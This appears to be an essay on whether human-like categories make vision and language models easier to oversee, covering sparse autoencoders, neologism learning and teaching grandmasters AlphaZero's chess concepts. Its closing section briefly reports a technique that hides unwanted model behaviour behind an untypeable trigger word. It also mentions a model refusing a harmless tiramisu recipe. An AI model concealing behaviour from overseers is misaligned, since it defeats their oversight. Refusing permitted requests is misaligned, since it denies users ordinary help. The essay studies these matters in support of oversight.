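The two teams converted fine labels into broad ones differently, which can change the label the ranger sees. Suppose a model gives a picture a 30% chance of being a roe deer, 30% of being a red deer and 40% of being a fox. Chen and colleagues took the most likely fine label and looked up its broad class, which would give "fox". Pirovano and colleagues added up the probabilities within each broad class, which would give "deer" at 60%. A developer who has the probabilities can add them up to offer basic-level labels without retraining the model, and may make fewer mistakes than with a lookup table.

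### Labels that are too broad

Broad labels can also hide bad reasons for correct answers. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 138,000 photographs of 500 animal species, using labels that ranged from species to phylum, a very broad zoological group. They then used the networks' internal activity to locate the animal in each picture.

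The networks at first got better at locating animals as the training labels became broader. With a standard method, the improvement reached 5.1 points on the researchers' scale. Training on 50 pictures from each of 184 families worked as well as training on all 138,000 pictures labeled by species. But when the labels were phyla, the networks got worse at locating animals, even though they named the phylum very accurately. Cole and colleagues suggest that the networks had begun to rely on the whole scene, such as whether it showed land or water.

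This is the same problem as with the roe deer in its clearing. If the ranger's model had to learn only "mammal" and "fish", it could do well by looking for water, and the ranger would see mostly correct labels. The intermediate levels that worked best include some everyday categories, such as deer, which are a zoological family. This gives some support to labels near the basic level, for a reason unrelated to human psychology. However, Cole and colleagues used one zoological rank at a time, and the best rank may differ between kinds of animal.

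### Keeping several levels

Training on broad labels does the most harm when people need a distinction that the labels omit, such as between fawns and adult deer or between death caps and edible mushrooms. Ahn's networks kept much of the detail that their labels left out, but a lion and a gazelle are easier to tell apart than two species of deer. A developer would have to test the distinctions that matter before removing them from the training labels.

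Keeping the fine labels and adding broader ones is usually safer. This takes little work if the fine labels already exist, because each one determines the broader labels above it. Adding fine labels to broad ones takes much more, since someone has to look again at every example labeled "deer" to decide which species it is. Some cases are awkward even with a good hierarchy. Wang and Cottrell had to decide whether a minivan was a car or a van, and used whichever category came first in the tree.

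Peterson and colleagues show one way to train on two levels at once. They gave a network separate outputs for basic and narrow names, and counted errors in both equally:

total error = ½ × basic-level error + ½ × subordinate error

Another option is to train on broad classes first and finer ones later, as Ahn and colleagues did. Mehta and Bonner propose something similar as a next step for their eight classes. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* suggests that learning the basic level first might help because most breeds of dog look like dogs, so a network can refine what it has already learned. Atypical kinds, such as penguins, may be exceptions.

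The order can matter, as Peterson's similarity scores showed. Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Nested levels also wouldn't help the ranger find the animals that need a vet, because the model would need separate labels for limps and mange.

Separate outputs could also help the ranger. When a model calculates the probability of "deer" by adding up its probabilities for each deer species, the two levels are always consistent. Separate outputs might conflict, with "fox" at one level and "roe deer" at the other, and the ranger could take this as a sign to look at the picture more closely. None of these studies tested whether such conflicts would point people to real mistakes.

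## Whether human-like structure makes a model's features easier to read

According to premise 5, a model with human-level categories is easier to oversee. No published trial seems to have compared how many mistakes overseers catch in models with and without such categories. Researchers have tested the narrower questions of whether people can tell what a feature inside a model responds to, and whether this is easier in models that represent similarity more as people do. If it is easier, the ranger might be able to tell that a model based a correct label of "roe deer" on the clearing and not on the animal.

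### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers in a model's representation are hard to read one at a time, because a single number may be high for several unrelated things, such as deer, car wheels and red cloth. The usual explanation is that a model encodes more features than it has numbers, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull them apart. Its first half turns the representation x into a much longer list, in which almost all entries are zero. Its second half tries to rebuild x from this list. Each entry has its own direction in the representation, and adding up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by the size of its entry, gives an approximation x̂. In its simplest form, training reduces

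‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active entries)

where the first part is the rebuilding error and λ is the price of each active entry. Each entry in the long list is a feature, and researchers say that it fires when it is above zero. To find out what a feature represents, people look at the inputs that make it fire most strongly.

Nothing in this procedure refers to human concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) argues that neither an autoencoder's design nor its accuracy in reconstructing its input guarantees features that people would recognize, so researchers have to test for recognizable features separately.

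### Pointing to features and describing them

Earlier tests of this kind were often multiple-choice. People saw pictures that made a feature fire strongly and pictures that did not, then chose which of two new pictures would also make it fire. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people can often pass such a test by ruling out the wrong picture. A control experiment replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the feature. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for the other. When scores from an earlier ranking were compared with these baselines instead, the two models swapped places.

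Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no wrong picture to rule out. They compared a small and a medium-sized image classifier (ViT-S and ViT-B) with four foundation models, which developers train on huge collections of pictures so that other systems can build on them. The medium classifier's autoencoder had 7,680 features, at most 38 of which could fire for any one patch of a picture. To get comparable features from every model, they took one picture from each of 559 broad categories and looked up the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction.

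For each feature, participants saw nine pictures in which it fired strongly, heatmaps showing where it fired, and an artificial image designed to activate it. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new picture. In the second, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

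The score for a click depends on p, the share of the picture where the feature is less active than at the clicked spot, and m, the share where it is less active than average. The score is

p / 2m if p is below m, and ½ + (p − m) / (2 − 2m) otherwise.

A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. If a click lands on a spot more active than 90% of the picture, it scores 0.75 when the feature is concentrated in a small area (m = 0.8) and 0.9 when the activity is more spread out (m = 0.5). Random clicks would average 0.35 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the formula does not favor concentrated features.

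The researchers used an image-and-text model to score how well each description fitted the parts of the pictures where the feature fired. Descriptions of unrelated features scored 0.19. The researchers also used a language model to score how much different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. The table gives the median scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Pointing | Fit of descriptions | Agreement | Confidence |
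|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Medium classifier | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The medium classifier was easier to read than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. People's confidence was a poor guide to how readable a model was. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in the fit of descriptions.

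Colin and colleagues correlated these scores with other properties of the six models to find out what makes a model readable. Only the correlations in the first two rows of the next table were statistically significant.

| Property of the model | Pointing | Fit of descriptions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of its features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity judgments (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
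| Coarse similarity judgments (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Boundary judgments (Levels) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Fine similarity judgments (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine similarity judgments (NIGHTS, another dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Relying on the same parts of pictures as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Classification accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing pictures into labeled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
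| Telling which parts belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Locality, the strongest predictor, measures how concentrated a feature's activity is within a picture. For a heatmap with n values x, it is

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

In a picture with four squares, a feature that fires in one square scores 1, one that fires equally in two scores 0.59, and one that fires equally in all four scores 0. A concentrated feature gives people something definite to point at, such as an antler, while a diffuse one makes them guess what a large part of the scene has in common. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it scored almost nine points higher in pointing than DINOv2.

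Colin and colleagues explain the coarse judgments in a similar way. People are more likely to understand a feature if it groups things they consider broadly similar.

### What six models can establish

The link with coarse similarity is tentative because each correlation is based on only six models. For pointing, the correlation was 0.84, with a published p-value of 0.036. With six models and no ties, a rank correlation can be 0.83 or 0.89 but nothing in between, so the published 0.84 probably involves ties or a different formula. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.83 in either direction would occur 5.8% of the time, and one of at least 0.89 would occur 3.3% of the time, so the result is very close to the usual 5% threshold. For coarse judgments on Levels, the correlation was 0.71 and the p-value was 0.11.

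The researchers also tested 33 correlations, between three measures of readability and eleven properties, including one from the appendix. One or two of these would probably look significant even if nothing were related, and the paper does not mention correcting for this. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0015, and only the link between locality and the fit of descriptions would pass.

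The lack of a significant result also proves little. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is largely independent of how well a model performs, but in this sample, the models that were better at dividing pictures into regions tended to have features that people described less well. That correlation (−0.77) is almost as strong as those for coarse similarity on THINGS.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the coarse judgments that Muttenthaler and colleagues reported for Levels. Four kinds of model appear in both studies. Before AligNet training, DINOv2 agreed with people most often, followed by SigLIP, the small classifier and the medium classifier. In pointing, these four ranked in the opposite order. The two teams may have used different model versions or layers, but if such choices can reverse the order, a correlation across six models is weak evidence for changing how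 models are trained.

Even a reliable link would be evidence for broad categories rather than basic ones, because a model can do well on coarse judgments without having a distinct group for deer. The study also compared existing models without changing any of them. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse similarity may be correlated, in which case human-like similarity might not be what makes the features readable.

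### Before and after training

Separating these explanations would require measuring how readable a model's features are before and after training it on human similarity judgments. Colin and colleagues consider such training promising, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked their trained models with people, but they asked how similar pictures were, not what individual features represented.

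*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether human-like structure makes a model's features easier to read. The researchers described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions, which resemble an autoencoder's features but were derived from the similarities between pictures. They then measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models. For 1,059 of the dimensions, people looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values and judged whether they shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. People recognized nothing in common among the pictures for 78% of the dimensions most specific to one model, compared with only 4% of the most widely shared ones.

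Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models after training on human similarity judgments. In eight of them, the dimensions had become more like those of other models. Together, the two findings suggest that the training could make models easier to read. But people judged dimensions from the original 162 models, not the nine retrained ones. Training might also make a dimension more common without making it clearer. AligNet's students learned from a single strong teacher, so they could resemble other models more for reasons unrelated to the human judgments. Comparing them with students of a teacher that had not learned from people would help determine whether the human judgments caused the change.

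AligNet training also may not make features easier to read because it changes how similar whole pictures are to each other in the model's representation, while readability depends on individual features. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) studied a related distinction between translating one model's representation into another's and matching the two models' concepts one to one. In their experiments, training for either goal did not reliably achieve the other. The same may be true of models and people, so a model could agree with the ranger about which animals are similar and still have features that the ranger can't understand.

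Another kind of training more directly addresses the problem in the example of the roe deer in its clearing. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes models that learned to rely on the same parts of pictures as people do. They became more accurate, and one of them relied far less on the surroundings. This might prevent some mistakes, but these results measure where a model finds its evidence, not whether people can read its features. In their comparison, Colin and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the two.

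Testing features on people is slow, so developers may use an automatic score instead. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several common scores for vision autoencoders with one that they had checked in a user study. For their score, a captioning model describes each patch of a picture. A language model uses the captions to guess what makes a feature fire, then uses that guess to predict how strongly the feature will fire in other patches. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the feature's actual responses. The common scores, such as how few features fire at once, correlated neither with this score nor with each other. A developer who relied on one of them might conclude that training had made a model's features easier to read when people would find them no easier.

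### How the tool sets the level of detail

When people inspect a model with a sparse autoencoder, the level of detail they see depends not only on the model but also on how many features the autoencoder has. A small autoencoder may have a single feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate features for commas, periods and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting.

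Splitting results from the penalty on active features. Suppose a model represents a roe deer as the sum of two directions, one for deer in general and one for what is special about roe deer. An autoencoder could use a feature for each direction, but both would fire for every roe deer, giving a penalty of 2λ. It could instead use one feature whose direction is the sum of the two, which would give the same reconstruction error with a penalty of only λ. If the autoencoder has enough features, training therefore favors a separate one for each species, even if the model itself uses the general category.

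Sometimes only part of a general feature disappears, which researchers call feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. One feature in an autoencoder with 300 features fired for words such as "she" and "girl" and for names such as "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the closest match did not fire for "Lily", because that name had its own feature. Someone who looked only at the general feature might wrongly conclude that the model did not treat Lily as a female name.

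Larger autoencoders can also combine categories that cut across each other. With three colors and three shapes, an autoencoder can describe any colored shape using six features, one for each color and one for each shape, but two must fire each time. If it instead has nine features, one for each combination, such as blue squares, only one must fire. Similarly, an autoencoder for the ranger's model might have a feature for deer at dusk, although the ranger thinks of the animal and the time of day separately.

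Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether an autoencoder of some size finds a model's true features, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2, an early language model. The larger one had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, and adding such features to the smaller one tended to make it more accurate, so the smaller set was incomplete. But features from larger autoencoders could often be broken down further. A second autoencoder, trained on the features of a first, split one for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E, among others. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

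Even autoencoders of the same size can find different features in the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers they started from. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a version of Llama, shared only 30% of their features. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and many features found in only one of a pair were still easy to interpret. Two overseers could therefore each have a readable list of features for the same model and disagree about which categories it uses.

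Colin and colleagues found more stability in their vision models. Depending on the model, 50% to 84% of the features had a match in a second autoencoder, although they accepted looser matches than Paulo and Belrose did. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points.

### Several levels in one autoencoder

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep general features alongside specific ones. The list of features consists of nested groups, and each group has to rebuild the representation without the features outside it. In their main experiment, the groups contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. Training mainly reduces the sum of the errors,

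Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the approximation from the first m features alone. The smallest group has no room for every specific case, so it has to learn general features. A gap in one of these would now be costly. If the feature for deer stopped firing for roe deer, the smallest group would rebuild roe deer badly, even if a later group had a feature for them.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2, a small language model, by looking for features that represent the first letter of a word. The absorption rate was 0.49 for a standard autoencoder and 0.05 for the Matryoshka version. The Matryoshka version needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the standard version. But it captured slightly less of the variation in the model's representation (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In tests that used a language model to interpret the features,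 the two versions scored about the same. The researchers did not test how easily people could interpret them.

The levels can also correspond to a human taxonomy. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a Matryoshka autoencoder for photographs of living things. The researchers set its group sizes to 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each feature, they calculated how far down the taxonomy the 16 pictures that activated it most still shared a category. On average, features in later groups corresponded to narrower categories.

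This correspondence holds for averages and does not mean that each family has its own feature. The levels are also zoological ranks, so the ranger would have to take "bird" from the third group and "deer" from the fifth to get basic-level categories.

### Choosing the level in the tool

If one autoencoder can provide several levels, an overseer might choose among them without changing the model. This would keep the fine distinctions that coarser training could remove, and let the ranger and a deer biologist inspect the same model at different levels. A model may not need special training to have a human-like hierarchy. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the later layers of DINOv2 reflect ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. But DINOv2 was also one of the hardest models to read in the study by Colin and colleagues, so a familiar hierarchy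 does not guarantee that individual features are clear.

Absorption is a more serious problem for this approach. Suppose the ranger uses a "deer" feature to search for pictures that the model labeled "fox" even though its representation indicated a deer. If a "roe deer" feature has absorbed part of the "deer" feature, the search will miss every such mistake involving a roe deer. The ranger couldn't tell this from the results, because the "deer" feature would still fire for red deer and look like a feature for all deer.

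The ranger could count the general feature as active whenever any of the narrower ones fires, much as adding the probabilities of several species gives a probability for "deer". But this requires a complete list of the narrower features. Matryoshka autoencoders greatly reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that these autoencoders' features can still overlap, combine several concepts or vary between training runs. To look for stable features, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a 65,000-feature autoencoder seven times, carrying over the most influential general features each time, and ended up with a core of only 197.

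An overseer who already knows which category matters may not need an autoencoder. Martin-Linares and Ling cite a benchmark in which probes trained directly on a model's representation often matched or beat autoencoder features when labeled examples were available. The ranger could label some pictures of healthy and injured animals and train a probe for "needs a vet", although the model may not use the information the probe detects. Autoencoders are more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a feature for grassy clearings that influences the label "roe deer".

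### From readable features to caught mistakes

In the study by Colin and colleagues, people interpreted one feature at a time, and the researchers had already picked out the features that mattered for a prediction. An overseer such as the ranger would also need to find the features behind a particular label, confirm that they influenced it, notice any mistake and correct it. The participants did none of this, so the results do not show whether readable features would help people catch more mistakes.

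The number of features is also an obstacle. Participants gave about 36 responses each in 10 to 13 minutes, roughly one every 20 seconds. At that rate, a person would need about 43 hours to look once at each of the medium classifier's 7,680 features. Showing the ranger only the three most important features for each picture would be far quicker, but the ranger would then depend on the method that selects them.

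A model can have readable features and still make bad decisions. If the ranger learns that a feature for grassy clearings contributed strongly to the label "roe deer", the readable feature has helped expose a problem. But even if all the important features represent antlers, hooves and fur, the model may confuse two species of deer. Colin and colleagues warn that readability alone is not evidence of safety or reliability, since a readable model can still fail on unfamiliar pictures.

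People may also trust their readings of features too much. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, whose features they often misread. Across the six models, confidence was only weakly related to how well they did. A ranger who confidently misreads a feature might accept a wrong label that they would otherwise have checked against the photograph.

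## Teaching people the model's categories

Premise 6 is that no remedy takes fewer resources than training the model. An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and teach the overseer its categories. The ranger would keep "deer", "fox" and "bird" and also learn some of the model's types, much as birdwatchers keep "bird" and add "robin". Teaching matters most for types that no lookup table can translate, such as the one that covers all large animals at dusk, including deer and wild boar. The ranger has no word for this type but could learn one.

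### New words at a useful level

Hewitt and colleagues want people and machines to share such words, which they call neologisms. They think even the concepts that people and machines seem to share probably differ, so an existing word can mislead. For example, researchers found a single number inside a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that this number responds to whatever people call sentiment. A new word would remind people that they still have to find out what it responds to.

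A good new word is neither too detailed nor too general. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one person's table, a word that hardly anyone would use again. The word "thing" is too general because it applies to everything and so conveys very little information.

The basic level reflects a trade-off between how often a word applies and how much information it gives. The word for the chairs would have a category utility close to zero because it almost never applies, and "thing" has a category utility of exactly zero because it gives no information.

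People therefore still have to choose a level when they learn new words. A separate word for every combination of species, sex, age and coat wouldn't suit the ranger, who might need some of them only once a year. But each overseer can choose a level without changing the model, as with the levels of an autoencoder.

### Will the gap close by itself?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen again once machines surpass them. They are answering the objection, in line with the disputed convergence hypotheses, that people and models will come to share concepts anyway as models grow. They add that people still cannot explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer.

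The evidence from chess is mixed. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and is stronger than any person. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its stronger play.

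If strong play depends on unfamiliar concepts, the reply would lead us to expect that drop. But the drop was measured across the layers of one network, not between smaller and larger networks. The deeper layers might also contain less information about the board simply because they are used to choose a move.

Superhuman results do not always require superhuman concepts either. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of a machine's advantage: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A program that wins by calculating further ahead may use no concept that its opponents lack. The reply makes a lasting gap plausible, but doesn't establish that the gap will grow.

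### Are existing words enough?

Another objection is that people can describe any concept in ordinary language, at length if necessary. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

Researchers can test this reply with neologism learning. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers add an embedding for one new word and train only that embedding, so the model behaves as it did before on any prompt that doesn't contain the word.

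Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma 3 in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They took 700 questions, added a request that used a new word, and supplied answers that showed what the word meant, such as flattering ones. Training made the model more likely to give these answers than its usual ones.

The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. It had seen no definitions, but it described deliberately wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word and saw whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. They tested both single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To produce the longer ones, a second model condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions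 into one instruction.

The table shows how far each method moved the model's answers from its usual behavior (0%) toward the behavior in the training examples (100%). A score above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
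| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words did better on average, but only because of the answers that overuse "like". Without that row, the long descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. Even those answers can be described in ordinary English, as "use 'like' a lot", but the model didn't produce that description.

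All seven concepts began as ordinary English instructions, which the researchers gave to a stronger model to produce the training answers. The concepts could therefore hardly show that English lacks words for them. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with such instructions in another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word scored 95.5% and the instruction 94.8%, but for answers suited to children, the new word scored 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%.

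A fairer test needs a concept that people have no ready word for. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested one such concept, answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would be more likely to give than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. This supports the case for new words, although the researchers did not try a long description of the concept.

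New words have not yet combined as easily as "house" and "boat". Park and colleagues trained two words separately, and when they used both in one prompt, the score for child-friendly answers fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success when they trained three words together, but when they asked for all three kinds of answer at once, the combined score was still only 0.48 out of 1.

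### Words that mean something else to the model

Plug-in evaluation also revealed what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that affect a model in similar ways. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym of the new word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length of Gemini's answers fell from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had never been trained on the new word.

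This is good evidence that familiar words can mislead an overseer. Someone who read that a model was giving "lack" answers would probably think the answers were missing something, and would not guess that "lack" meant short.

Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the other synonyms. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms barely affected the answers, so they seem to reflect the starting point rather than what the word had come to mean. An overseer who relied on the model's own definitions would need to test each one.

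Passing plug-in evaluation doesn't prove that a description would help a person, because the test measures the description's effect on a model. "Lack" does fairly well on it. The long description for wrong answers scored 127%, so it made the answers worse than the examples it was supposed to describe. None of these studies tested whether people who learned a new word understood the model better or caught more of its mistakes.

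Most of the new words also taught human concepts to a model, while the ranger needs to learn the model's concepts. In an early experiment in their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues instead trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. The low-rated answers included refusals, such as one that withheld a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. This gives people a small hint about what the model rates as good.

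### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a direction v in its representation that separated the two. They chose the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

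v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the representations of the position after t moves in the better and the worse continuation. Keeping the sum small sets most entries of v to zero, which should remove irrelevant information. The researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that they would find concepts it had learned late.

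They then removed most of the candidates in two steps. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. This student practiced on some of these positions and then had to find the final version's moves in others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the researchers kept only the directions they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both steps.

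One of the surviving concepts shows how unfamiliar such ideas can be. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into moving a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough that AlphaZero could later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and still be better off. The same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

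The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones. They never saw names for the concepts or learned which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
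| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and any such set of results has a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero. A simpler test that counts only the eight gains and two losses gives a p-value of 0.11, so chance remains a possible explanation.

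The study also reports no human control group. The machine students improved much less when they practiced on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster practiced on random positions. The grandmasters' improvement might therefore come from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less prone to it. They call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed.

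Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to predict AlphaZero's moves, not to check them, because the scoring treated those moves as correct. A ranger who took a similar course might become good at guessing which label the model would choose, including the wrong ones. That could still help the ranger notice when the model behaves unusually, but to catch ordinary mistakes, the ranger would need an independent way to identify the animal.

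### Matching the lesson to the learner

A model that groups things very differently from people may also be a poor teacher. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 480 people. Each person saw a grid of items, such as stick-figure dinosaurs, that belonged to several categories. A simulated teacher labeled one example from each category, and the person had to sort the rest. The teacher chose its examples using its own grid, where some items were in different places. The more the two grids differed, the lower the representational alignment.

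People generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. A teacher that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 was about as effective as one that mislabeled 40% of the items and had an alignment of 0.8. However, the researchers calculated the effect of errors after the experiment and did not vary the error rate during the lessons. The benefit of alignment was also less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, an arrangement that many people did not seem to expect.

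This result could favor either remedy for the ranger. A model trained to be more human-like might teach its types better, but a teacher can also keep its own categories and choose examples with the learner's in mind. In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, teachers with access to the learners' grids did very well with a single student, but their advantage fell quickly as the class grew and the students' grids became more varied. One set of example pictures for a ranger, a vet and a deer biologist might therefore work less well than a separate set for each. The simulations used toy problems with a single lesson, and the students could not change how they saw the items, whereas the ranger's lessons would be meant to change that.

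Information about the learner seems to help human teachers too, at least a little. In an experiment reported in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), 101 people taught preferences to a program. Telling them what the program had understood improved the result by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment assumed that the people and the program described the world with the same features, so it did not test the mismatch that the ranger faces.

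Changing the model to suit the learner can make the model worse at its task, a risk that teaching people avoids. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026), researchers trained four robot-control models to match the representation of the vision model DINOv2. The two whose representations had been less useful than DINOv2's for predicting the right movements improved, and the two whose representations had been more useful got worse. If the model's types suit the ranger's job better than the ranger's own categories do, pulling the model towards the ranger's categories could likewise make it less useful for that job.

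### Time, numbers and concepts out of reach

Teaching takes a long time when there are many categories. In the owl experiment, students needed a week to learn ten species, and some failed. At that rate, 4,000 types would take almost eight years. A developer has to train each version of a model only once, but every new ranger would have to learn the types from the beginning, and a new version of the model might bring new types.

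The ranger would not need to learn all 4,000, though. Many would never occur in the reserve, and a lookup table could handle most of the others. That leaves perhaps a few dozen types that cut across the ranger's categories or where a mistake would matter. Teaching those might well be cheaper than retraining, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

Someone also has to find the types worth teaching. Schut and colleagues could search for them automatically because AlphaZero's calculations showed which continuation was better. The ranger's model has no such built-in comparison. A model could even contain a word that overseers never find. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tied unwanted behavior to a new word that users cannot type, which hid the behavior without removing it.

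Some concepts may be too complex for any person to learn. Hewitt and colleagues say that a new word works only if the learner can grasp its meaning with some help. The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be too hard even with help, but the players had limited time and could not try out their own moves against AlphaZero. The researchers' filter cannot show whether people can learn a concept, because a machine student may be able to learn concepts that no person can.

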